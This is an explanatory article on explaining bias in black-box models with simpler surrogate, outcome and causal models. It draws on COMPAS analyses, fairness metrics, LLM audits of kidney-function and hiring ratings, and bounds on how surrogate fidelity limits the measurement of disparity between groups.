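# Explaining a neural network's bias with a simpler causal or statistical model

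## What does it mean to explain a network's bias with a simpler model?

A neural network is a statistical model that learns from past examples to turn inputs into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Banks, employers and other organisations use networks and similar models to score people on how likely they are to repay a loan or do well in a job. A network's owner can look up every number inside it and still not know why it gave someone a particular score. In practice, it is a black box, a model whose outputs people can see without knowing how it produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is a trade secret.

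When the network's scores differ by ethnic group or sex, customers, managers and courts want to know why. One proposal is to build a simple model alongside the network, such as a short formula, a small decision tree or a diagram of causes, and explain that instead. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Whether the account is true of the network depends on what the simple model learned from and which question the person was asking.

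### One loan network and four people who ask about it

Suppose a bank uses a network, f, that reads an applicant's income, debts, age and postcode and returns a score S between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank approves the loan (D = 1) if S reaches a threshold and refuses it (D = 0) if not. Borrowers then repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). The network does not receive the applicant's ethnic group, which is the protected attribute A, a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The network can still treat ethnic groups differently, because a postcode can act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismisses "fairness through unawareness" for this reason.

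A refused loan applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could do about it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, considers what the standard tools could show her. A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution, might show that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. A counterfactual explanation might show that she would have got the loan at 50. Górski argues that neither gives her a legal justification, a reason why the bank was entitled to count her age at all, and that she needs one to defend her rights.

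According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), managers use explanations to keep a system reliable, trace odd behaviour and defend its outputs to customers. An auditor has to check the explanation as well as the network, so *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes a question about whether an explanation comes from the model that makes the decisions or from a second one. Auditors and supervisors also need more technical detail than customers do, according to international insurance guidance cited in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

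A regulator may have little interest in how the network works internally. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that financial regulators investigate whether a lender could have offered more loans to minority applicants without affecting default rates. Even a faithful description of f cannot answer that, because the question is about other models the lender could have built.

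### Three things an explanation can be about

These people want to know, in part, how the network turns inputs into scores. The answer depends only on f, so it would be the same even if nobody applied for a loan.

Why the bank's decisions differ between groups is a wider question, because the decisions also depend on who applies, where the threshold sits and what other rules the bank uses alongside the network. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates the effect of the threshold with a hypothetical company whose human recruiters used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company has no other information about anybody, so the best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If it hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The threshold adds 98 percentage points to a gap of 2, so a complete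 and correct explanation of the scores could still miss nearly all of the disparity in hiring.

Explaining why repayment differs between groups means studying wages, job losses, family savings and the like, not the network. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question of why a system denied an applicant credit from the question of why she is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. This confusion matters because explanations of models don't reliably match the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that the match varied substantially across pairings of dataset and model, even when average performance looked strong. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the process that generated the data before studying the black box, so that any mismatch between them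 shows up.

### Which simple model stands beside the network?

To build a surrogate, g, the bank feeds many applications to f, records S or D for each, and trains a readable model to reproduce those outputs. One measure of the surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which g and f agree. An outcome model is trained on what really happened, Y, rather than on the network's outputs. A causal model is a set of claims about the routes by which the protected attribute affects the output and how strong each route is. Someone has to justify the choice of routes, though data can help estimate their strengths.

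The outcome model is the easiest to mistake for an explanation of the network. Suppose the bank still has an old logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It learned from the same customers as the network and is about as accurate, but giving its weights to the auditor as an explanation could still misrepresent the network. If each model is wrong for 10% of applicants, the two can disagree on as many as 20%. Even where they agree, the regression may rely on income and the network on postcode. Statisticians use the term Rashomon effect for cases where many models reach similar accuracy while relying on different features. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that such models often differ substantially in fairness too.

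Coston and colleagues compared COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a set of models that predict about as well. COMPAS produced larger disparities between black and white defendants than any model in the set. Explaining one of those models as a stand-in for COMPAS would therefore have understated the disparities.

Outcome models have a second weakness. They describe even the world incompletely, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and warn that testing a model only on approved cases can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness.

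A surrogate at least has the right target, but it can reproduce the outputs and get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has used, so a fairly accurate surrogate could use the rule that a person is high-risk because he is black, even though the original model never uses race. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations, and the name fits any surrogate that has been checked only against outputs. A readable formula is not necessarily causal, either. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, note that regressions fitted to natural data will not show causal relations unless the analyst has accounted for the right set of other variables, which rarely happens.

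### Disparity, bias and two ways to measure

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in scores, decisions or errors, whether or not it is justified. A bias is a disparity, or a dependence on a protected attribute, that someone considers unjustified. Usage varies, however. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reserves "bias" for an unjustified direct causal effect and uses "disparity" when at least one link on a causal path is a bias. By these definitions, an insurer that selects customers by race shows racial bias, while one that selects by postcode, if that is unjustified, shows a location bias and a racial disparity.

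Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

Say that 1,000 people from each group apply to the bank.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| A = 1 | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

Demographic parity fails by 10 percentage points. Equalised odds, the measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares like with like on the real outcome. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default:

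P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Here are the same 2,000 decisions, split by what each applicant would do with a loan.

| Group | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 600 | 450 (75%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| A = 1 | 800 | 600 (75%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

Equalised odds holds exactly, and the 10-point gap in approvals arises entirely because more people in group A = 1 would repay. Approval rates can also match when equalised odds fails. If the bank approved all 600 good payers in group A = 0 and 600 people chosen at random from group A = 1, both approval rates would be 60%, but a good payer would be certain to get a loan in group A = 0 and have a 60% chance in group A = 1. Because of selective labels, a real bank could not fill in the second table from its own records.

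Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, since they use only the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. They proved that two situations with different causal structures, which most people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics. The bank therefore can't determine from these statistics alone whether its gap arises through income or through postcode.

### The vocabulary of causal models

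Answering that requires a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the loan example, one chain of arrows runs from ethnic group to income to score to decision. Income is a mediator (W) because the protected attribute, ethnic group, affects it, for example through discrimination at work, and income in turn affects the score. Age is a confounder (Z) if one ethnic group happens to be younger on average than the other, because age is then correlated with group and also affects the score, although group does not affect age.

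Differences caused through mediators are indirect effects, and those due to confounders are spurious effects. Spurious effects can still be harmful. If the network gives younger applicants lower scores, the younger group still gets fewer loans. A direct effect would require an arrow from A to S, which is absent here because f does not take A as an input.

A structural causal model replaces the arrows with equations. In the form that Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, set out, each variable is a function of the variables that point to it and of background factors, U, from outside the model. With t for the threshold, the loan example needs four equations:

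- W = f_W(A, Z, U_W)
- S = f(Z, W)
- D = 1 if S ≥ t, and 0 otherwise
- Y = f_Y(A, Z, W, U_Y)

The bank owns the second and third equations and can run them at any time. The first and fourth describe society, and the bank can only estimate them under assumptions. The second equation alone determines how the network scores people. Differences in decisions between groups depend on the first three equations and the association between age and group, while differences in repayment depend on the first and fourth.

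An intervention, written do(W = w), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. By contrast, the average score among applicants observed to have a given income, E(S | W = w), mixes the effect of income with the effects of other advantages that tend to accompany high incomes. To intervene on the network's input, the bank changes the income in each application, leaves the rest alone and runs f again. Nobody can change a person's ethnic group in this way, so any estimate of the effect of A on S depends on the causal diagram, which is itself open to dispute. For example, Plecko and Bareinboim list postcode as a confounder, while in the insurance example of *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* race affects where people live, which makes postcode a mediator.

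### COMPAS, the score behind much of the evidence

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed it in 1998, and criminal justice agencies use it in decisions about bail, supervision and parole. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the scores run from 1 to 10 and rank a defendant against a reference population of offenders. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk.

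COMPAS became well known among researchers through *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the investigative newsroom ProPublica published in 2016 along with its data. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It matched these people to later criminal records and ended up with 7,214 pretrial defendants whom it could follow for two years. ProPublica's counts are enough to compute both fairness measures.

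| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, all defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Medium or high score, among those who reoffended | 72% | 52% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Demographic parity fails in the first row and equalised odds in the next two. The last row is much closer to equal and bears on a third measure, sufficiency, which *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) defines as the outcome being independent of the protected attribute once the score is known. The disparity is clear, but whether it counts as bias is disputed. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS itself. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*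 (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the files on two-year reoffending, which many later studies have reused.

Outsiders do not know for certain what kind of model COMPAS is. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The company's guide gives the violent-reoffending score as a weighted sum of five items, which include age and history of violence but not race, and it omits the weights. Journalists and academics have often written that the model has 137 inputs, which is the length of the questionnaire, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that six inputs enter the risk assessment. The printed formula may also be incomplete. If it were complete, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*,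 plotted the Broward County scores and found a bend. For general reoffending, the raw score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, and by only 0.021 a year after 50. They concede that only the designers could confirm their reconstruction.

Rudin and colleagues also state that COMPAS is not a machine-learning method, but the product of years of sociological study. So it is a black box because it is secret, and it may be quite simple inside. Applying evidence about explaining COMPAS to a bank's neural network takes some care. The bank can run f on any application it invents, but the people who tried to explain COMPAS had only a fixed list of past scores, and they had none of the questionnaire's 12 items on work and education or its 10 on drug use.

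## What does a simple model fitted to the network's outputs reveal?

To build its surrogate, g, the bank collects past or invented applications with their scores and chooses a type of model people can read. A linear model has one weight per feature. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and a rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that matches determines the output. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds their values, so the score can rise with age until 40 and then fall, which a single weight cannot express.

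Next, a computer adjusts g until its outputs lie as close as possible to the network's. For scores, analysts usually minimise the mean squared error over the n applications, where x_i stands for everything g reads about application i:

L(g) = (1/n) Σ (S_i − g(x_i))²

The real outcome, Y, does not appear in this formula. Analysts often report fidelity as R² = 1 − L(g) / Var(S). It equals 1 when g reproduces every score and 0 when g does no better than giving everyone the average score. Even when R² is high, g can make large errors on a small group.

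The last step is to check how much the fitted model depends on the protected attribute and on proxies, and the result depends heavily on which features the analyst included. Suppose the bank's network gives applicants from one district a score of 0.5 and everyone else 0.8. In group A = 0, 70% of applicants live in that district, and in group A = 1, 20% do. A linear surrogate that includes both district and ethnic group reproduces the scores perfectly, with a weight of −0.3 on the district and 0 on ethnic group. If the analyst leaves the district out, the weight on ethnic group becomes 0.15, because the two groups' average scores are 0.59 and 0.74. Both weights are correct, since the network's scores depend only on district but are still much lower on average for one group. That gap is the district's 0.3 penalty multiplied by the difference in the share of each group living there, 0.3 × (0.7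 − 0.2) = 0.15. An auditor who finds a zero weight on ethnic group therefore still has to check how every other weighted feature differs between groups.

A surrogate for a network that reads text would be unreadable if it had a weight for every possible phrase. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, described school essays by 61 measures, such as sentence length and punctuation errors, and used these to predict the scores that six essay-marking networks gave. Their best surrogates reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on essays held back from training. These were random forests, which average many decision trees and are themselves hard to read, so the paper used a feature attribution method to explain them. Feature names can also mislead. For example, the measure labelled as average word frequency was computed from word length.

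### From extracted trees to distillation

The idea dates from the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data in the lower branches because each question splits the cases. *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes how TREPAN generates extra cases for branches that have few and has the network label them. The program always expands the branch that would most raise the tree's fidelity to the network. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) explains that researchers call such black-box methods "pedagogical", while "decompositional" methods derive rules from the connections inside the network.

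Early methods did not guarantee that the simple model would match the network. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculated how many cases an analyst must label to get such a guarantee. They tested four language models on sentences that gave a person's period of birth, region and occupation and left a gap for "he" or "she". Their sample sizes were meant to ensure, with 90% probability, that a tree with few enough errors on the sample would agree with the language model at least 80% of the time. Occupation mattered most, and rules linking "nurse" to "she" made up half of the common rules in the extracted trees. The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that some tree of the permitted size matches the language model exactly. It wasn't needed here, because the template allows only 360 sentences and the researchers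 could have tested them all.

Engineers first used model distillation to train small models that imitate large ones but run faster. Researchers later used it to explain networks, by training a readable model to imitate the network. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) write the goal as g(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the network and g is the simpler model. They distinguish surrogates that imitate the whole network from local ones, such as LIME, that imitate it only around a single case. They call the resulting explanation a hypothesis about why the network gave its output.

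### Comparing a surrogate with an outcome model

A surrogate shows how scores vary with the features, but not whether actual outcomes vary the same way. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) therefore fits both a surrogate and an outcome model to the same people, using the same features. The method is designed for outsiders who have past scores and outcomes but cannot run the black box.

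Both models belong to the same additive class:

output = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here h_i is the curve for feature i, and h_ij is an optional term for two features that act together. The outcome model's output is on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Because each model is a sum of these terms, an analyst can subtract one model's age curve from the other's. An analyst has no obvious way to do that with two decision trees that test different conditions in a different order.

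Suppose the bank fits the surrogate and the outcome model as linear models, using least squares on the same applicants. The surrogate's weight on ethnic group minus the outcome model's weight is then exactly the weight the bank would get by fitting the score's error, S − Y. If the surrogate's weight is 0 and the outcome model's is 0.05, the score underrates group A = 1 by 5 percentage points relative to group A = 0, among applicants who are alike on the other features. With curves in place of weights, this equality holds only roughly, but the difference still indicates whom the score overrates or underrates compared with the recorded outcomes. Because of selective labels, the bank could make this comparison only for applicants it had approved.

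Tan and colleagues had to put scores and outcomes on a common scale before comparing them. The Chicago police had a score from 0 to 500 that estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Actual risk hardly changed with the score below 350 but rose steeply above that. The researchers transformed the scores, without changing their order, so that they had a linear relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. They did the same with the online lender Lending Club's scores, while the other two scores needed no correction. Without this step, two curves could differ simply because their scales differed. But the step also removes any general tendency of the score to exaggerate or understate risk, which an auditor might want to know about.

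To separate real differences from noise, the researchers retrained both models on many random splits of the data and computed a 95% confidence interval for each difference between curves. Each interval covers only one point on a curve, such as age 50, so an analyst who scans a whole curve should expect a few points to stand out by chance.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a formula they already knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple score for whether a person stopped by New York police would have a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied this formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, each described by 40 features, and fitted a surrogate to the results. The surrogate had weights of 3, 1 and 1 on the right features and 0 on the rest. This was an easy test because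 the formula is itself additive and the data contained every feature it uses.

The Chicago data provided a harder test because nobody outside the police knew the formula for the score. The police released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. The researchers gave the surrogate all 16. The eight that the police said were unused, which included race and sex, had no weight in it. Those eight did have weight in the outcome model, because they help predict who is involved in shootings.

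If the police had published the outcome model as an explanation of their score, readers would have wrongly concluded that the score used race and sex. The opposite error is just as possible, because an outcome model might give no weight to a feature that a network relies on heavily if the network learned a pattern that doesn't hold in the real world.

However, the flat curve for race in Chicago does not prove that the score treats racial groups alike. Tan and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's curve for race can also reveal whether a model that does not use race as an input is biased. But in the loan example, the surrogate put zero weight on ethnic group because it also had the proxy, even though one group scored 0.15 lower. The researchers note that removing race from the inputs makes such bias harder to detect.

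Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much a surrogate and an outcome model can differ. He trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model (the surrogate) to the network's predictions and another (the outcome model) to the real costs.

| Model | R² against the network's predictions | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
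| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear outcome model | not reported | 0.78 |

The surrogate is a close copy of the network and a worse guide to costs than a linear model that never saw the network.

The comparison can also reveal differences that no one was looking for. Tan and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for Lending Club loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The effect was much smaller in the surrogate than in the outcome model, which could mean that the company was slow to update its scores.

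### What the comparison found in COMPAS

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to ProPublica's data on COMPAS. The two models agreed closely on the number of prior offences. They disagreed on race, sex and some ages:

| Feature | Surrogate of COMPAS, compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Race | Higher risk for African Americans and lower risk for Caucasians |
| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men |
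| Age 18 and 19 | Low risk, where the outcome model has its highest risk |
| Age 20 to 70 | Very similar |
| Over 70 | Different, with a much less certain outcome model |

The result on race looks like evidence of bias, but the researchers list other possible causes of such gaps. Either model could be wrong about small groups. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70 and 19% were women. COMPAS may also have a simpler form than the outcome model. When the researchers allowed features to interact, being very young interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. A formula without such interactions might have to rate all young defendants lower to avoid overrating some of them. The designers of COMPAS may also have deliberately kept it simple for rare cases such as the very old. Finally, COMPAS may use information that ProPublica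 did not have. The outcomes are also questionable, since historical discrimination against African Americans may have affected them.

They devised a test for missing information. If a feature that is absent from the data affects both the score and the real outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model should make errors on the same people, so the analyst checks whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came very close to it. The COMPAS correlation is weak, but it suggests that ProPublica's data lack something important.

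The surrogate's fidelity supports the same conclusion. Its typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, and a random forest did no better. The amount of training data made little difference. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The error therefore probably came from missing information about each person, and the data did lack the questionnaire's items on work, education and drug use.

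This considerably weakens the finding on race. If the missing answers differ between black and white defendants, race may stand in for them in the surrogate, as in Rudin's example. The result for 18- and 19-year-olds may have a similar cause. In the reconstruction by Rudin, Wang and Coker, the raw COMPAS score falls with age up to 33. That would put the youngest defendants at the highest risk, the opposite of what the surrogate shows. Teenagers have had little time to build up a criminal history, so a surrogate that lacks some of the history items could attribute their lower scores to age when the cause is a short record.

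The test detects a missing feature only if that feature helps to predict the outcome, so it can miss features that someone auditing for bias would especially want to find. If a score penalised people for something with no bearing on reoffending, leaving it out would cause errors in the surrogate but not in the outcome model, and the two models' errors would not be correlated.

### Surrogates of language models

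Someone who can query the network can avoid most of these problems by inventing the cases. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used invented cases to audit three large language models for racial bias. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A standard equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Scientists have since rejected that adjustment, and the 2021 version omits it.

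The researchers simulated 20,000 patients, drawing age, sex, creatinine and race independently. They described each patient in a sentence and asked each language model for an estimate. They then fitted a surrogate with the same form as the old equation:

estimate = μ × (creatinine terms) × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so ordinary linear regression can find the constants. The number of interest is ε, which would be 1 if race made no difference.

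| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients (ε) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149–1.158 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224–1.230 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005–1.010 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 1.144–1.170 |
| 2021 equation | none | |

GPT-4 thus estimated a Black patient's kidney function as about 15% higher than that of a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine. Such an overestimate can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier is well above the one in the rejected equation, so the model was not simply repeating that equation. All three models are now old, and these figures are weak evidence about their successors.

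This evidence is much firmer than the COMPAS result. Race was independent of the other features in the simulated patients, so it could not be a proxy for any of them, and the surrogate had every patient detail in the description. The surrogates' R² was between 0.84 and 0.96. However, the language models' answers clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' estimates varied smoothly. Han and colleagues count this smoothness as an advantage, but for an audit it is a difference between g and f. They describe the method as a red flag and warn that finding no bias does not prove there is none, because the analyst may have chosen the wrong variables or too simple a formula.

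A hiring audit shows the danger of using too simple a formula. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with each of 16 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate all 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale. A linear model fitted to the ratings reached an R² of 0.90. Its weights on female and Arabic-sounding names were +0.002 and +0.001, neither distinguishable from zero, so an auditor who stopped there could have reported no bias.

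The researchers then let the weight of each qualification differ by group. A candidate with an Arabic-sounding name who matched the job perfectly now scored 0.026 points lower than a European man. Having too little experience lowered such candidates' scores by 0.071 points less than it lowered European men's, and having no track record on the platform lowered them by 0.068 points more. These differences had almost cancelled out in the average. They are tiny compared with the general penalty of 2.25 points for too little experience, but they show that an additive surrogate can give a group zero weight even when the network judges that group by different standards. Demographic characteristics mattered more when the researchers asked the network to rank candidates side by side.

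A variant of the surrogate is designed to find such patterns directly. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) change the protected attribute in each case, along with any features that depend on it, and record whether the decision flips. They then train a readable decision tree to predict the flips, whose rules describe where the discrimination happens. They tried this on a simulated hiring program in which ethnicity affects an applicant's college rank, and college rank affects the decision. Changing ethnicity flipped 2,250 of 30,000 decisions. The rules covered 98% of the flips and correctly traced them to college rank, though it took 97 rules. The method also requires a causal assumption, because the analyst must decide beforehand which features change with ethnicity.

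In a real audit, nobody knows which biases exist, so it is hard to tell how many the auditor misses. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, avoided this problem by planting flaws. They trained eight models, two of them neural networks, to predict death or disability after a stroke, and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, they lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, which is what a bias against a small group could look like. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional program, written with knowledge of the kinds of flaw, found all 24.

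GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the models, 60% failed. Most of the failures concerned real but small effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor therefore has to test each suspicion on the network before reporting it.

The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote as part of each audit had a mean R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted in the usual way. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, at 0.941. Giving GPT-6 Astra the internal weights of the two unflawed networks hardly helped, raising the R² from 0.947 to 0.951. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's but harder to read. They typically had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42, which is still a lot to show a patient or a judge.

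## How closely must the simple model match the network?

A bank might report that its surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of applications. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this kind of output comparison as a common test of a surrogate. But 90% agreement can be far too low for studying bias, because the whole disparity may lie in the other 10%.

### How far apart the two disparities can be

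Let Δ_f be the network's disparity, its approval rate in group A = 1 minus its approval rate in group A = 0. Let Δ_g be the same difference for the surrogate's decisions. In each group a, the surrogate approves some people whom the network refuses, a share u_a of the group, and refuses some whom the network approves, a share v_a. The two models therefore disagree on a share e_a = u_a + v_a, while their approval rates differ by u_a − v_a. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

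Δ_g − Δ_f = (u₁ − v₁) − (u₀ − v₀)

Each bracket lies between −e_a and e_a, so:

|Δ_g − Δ_f| ≤ e₀ + e₁

The error reaches this limit if every mistake the surrogate makes either favors one group or disadvantages the other. Here is an example with 100 applicants in each group.

| Group | Network approves | Surrogate approves | Applicants on whom they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
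| A = 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The surrogate g agrees with the network on 90% of cases in both groups, but it does not reproduce the network's 20-point disparity between them. An auditor who saw only g would conclude that demographic parity holds.

Errors about small groups are easier to miss, because they hardly affect overall fidelity. Suppose group A = 0 makes up 10% of applicants, and the network approves 20% of them and 70% of everyone else. A surrogate matches the network perfectly for the majority but approves 70% of the minority, including everyone the network approves. It is wrong about half the minority, yet its overall fidelity is still 95% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). It shows no disparity in approval rates, while the network's disparity is 50 percentage points.

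If the simple model and the network disagree on a share e of all applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share p, the disparity can be wrong by up to e/p. With a 10% minority, a bank that wants to guarantee an error of at most 2 percentage points needs the two models to agree on 99.8% of all applicants. The 80% agreement that Ozaki and colleagues aimed for would allow an error of up to 40 points even between groups of equal size.

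A similar problem arises when a network makes the same decision in most cases. If it refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 95% without explaining any of the network's decisions. *Unifying VXAI* notes that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each outcome when the data are this unbalanced.

These are worst cases. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved an exact version: the surrogate's disparity minus the network's, Δ_g − Δ_f, equals the surrogate's mean error in one group minus its mean error in the other. The surrogate therefore preserves the disparity if its errors cancel out within each group, or if they are equally large and in the same direction in both groups.

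A linear surrogate that includes the protected attribute and is fitted by least squares has a mean error of zero in each group on the data used to fit it. It therefore reproduces the network's gap in average scores on that data exactly, however low its R². But once the bank applies a threshold to the scores, the surrogate's gap in decisions can differ from the network's.

Without the protected attribute, even a surrogate with a very high R² can misstate the gap between groups. The predictions of GPT-6 Astra's surrogates, for example, still differed from those of Liu and Yang's audited models by 0.126 on average on the log-odds scale. For a patient at 50% risk, that is about 3 percentage points. If a surrogate overestimated risk by that much on average in one group and underestimated it by that much in the other, the gap in average risk could be wrong by about 6 points.

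A bank that knows its applicants' ethnic groups can compute the disparity, Δ_f, directly from the network's decisions, but it needs a surrogate to find out where the disparity comes from. A surrogate that doesn't reproduce the disparity can't help with that. The bank should therefore publish Δ_f and Δ_g side by side, along with e₀ and e₁.

### Fidelity measured group by group

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much the match between real surrogates and their models varies across groups. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and explained each model with four methods. Two of these methods, an additive model and a small decision tree, were surrogates for the whole model. The results for the neural networks are in percentage points, averaged over five repetitions. The first two columns of figures give the difference in fidelity between groups.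 The last two give the difference in mean error, which by their theorem equals the surrogate's error in estimating the disparity.

| Prediction | Groups | Fidelity gap, additive | Fidelity gap, tree | Error in disparity, additive | Error in disparity, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
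| Death in intensive care | Sex | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

These surrogates came much closer to the true disparity than the worst case allows, but an error of nearly 5 points could still change an auditor's verdict. The figures for law students are averages over pairs of groups, so they don't show that the additive model's fidelity for one racial group was 13.5 points below the overall average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

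A fidelity gap between groups is also a poor guide to how much the simple model misstates the disparity. On the income data, the local method LIME had a fidelity gap of 20.6 points between men and women but misstated the disparity by only 0.8 points. The gap still matters to individuals, because members of one group are more likely to receive an explanation of a decision the network did not make.

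Giving the tree equal numbers of training cases from each group did not reliably narrow the fidelity gap, and for one model it made the gap much larger. Making the network fairer worked better. For the law students, it cut the tree's fidelity gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the network's own disparity fell only from 14 points to 9. That disparity fell to about 1 point only when the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass.

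Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, investigated where such gaps come from. They simulated data on 20,000 people, so that they could change one property of the data at a time, and explained the resulting models with LIME. A shortage of data about the minority did little harm, producing a fidelity gap of at most 1.6 points. Omitting a relevant variable from the model also produced a gap of at most 1.6 points, and training on an unrepresentative part of one group produced one of 4.5 points.

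The gap grew far larger, to 28 points for a neural network, when the same feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. A network trained on such data may well apply different standards to the two groups, as Gemini did in the hiring study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Explanations could then be least faithful in the cases that bias auditors most need to understand.

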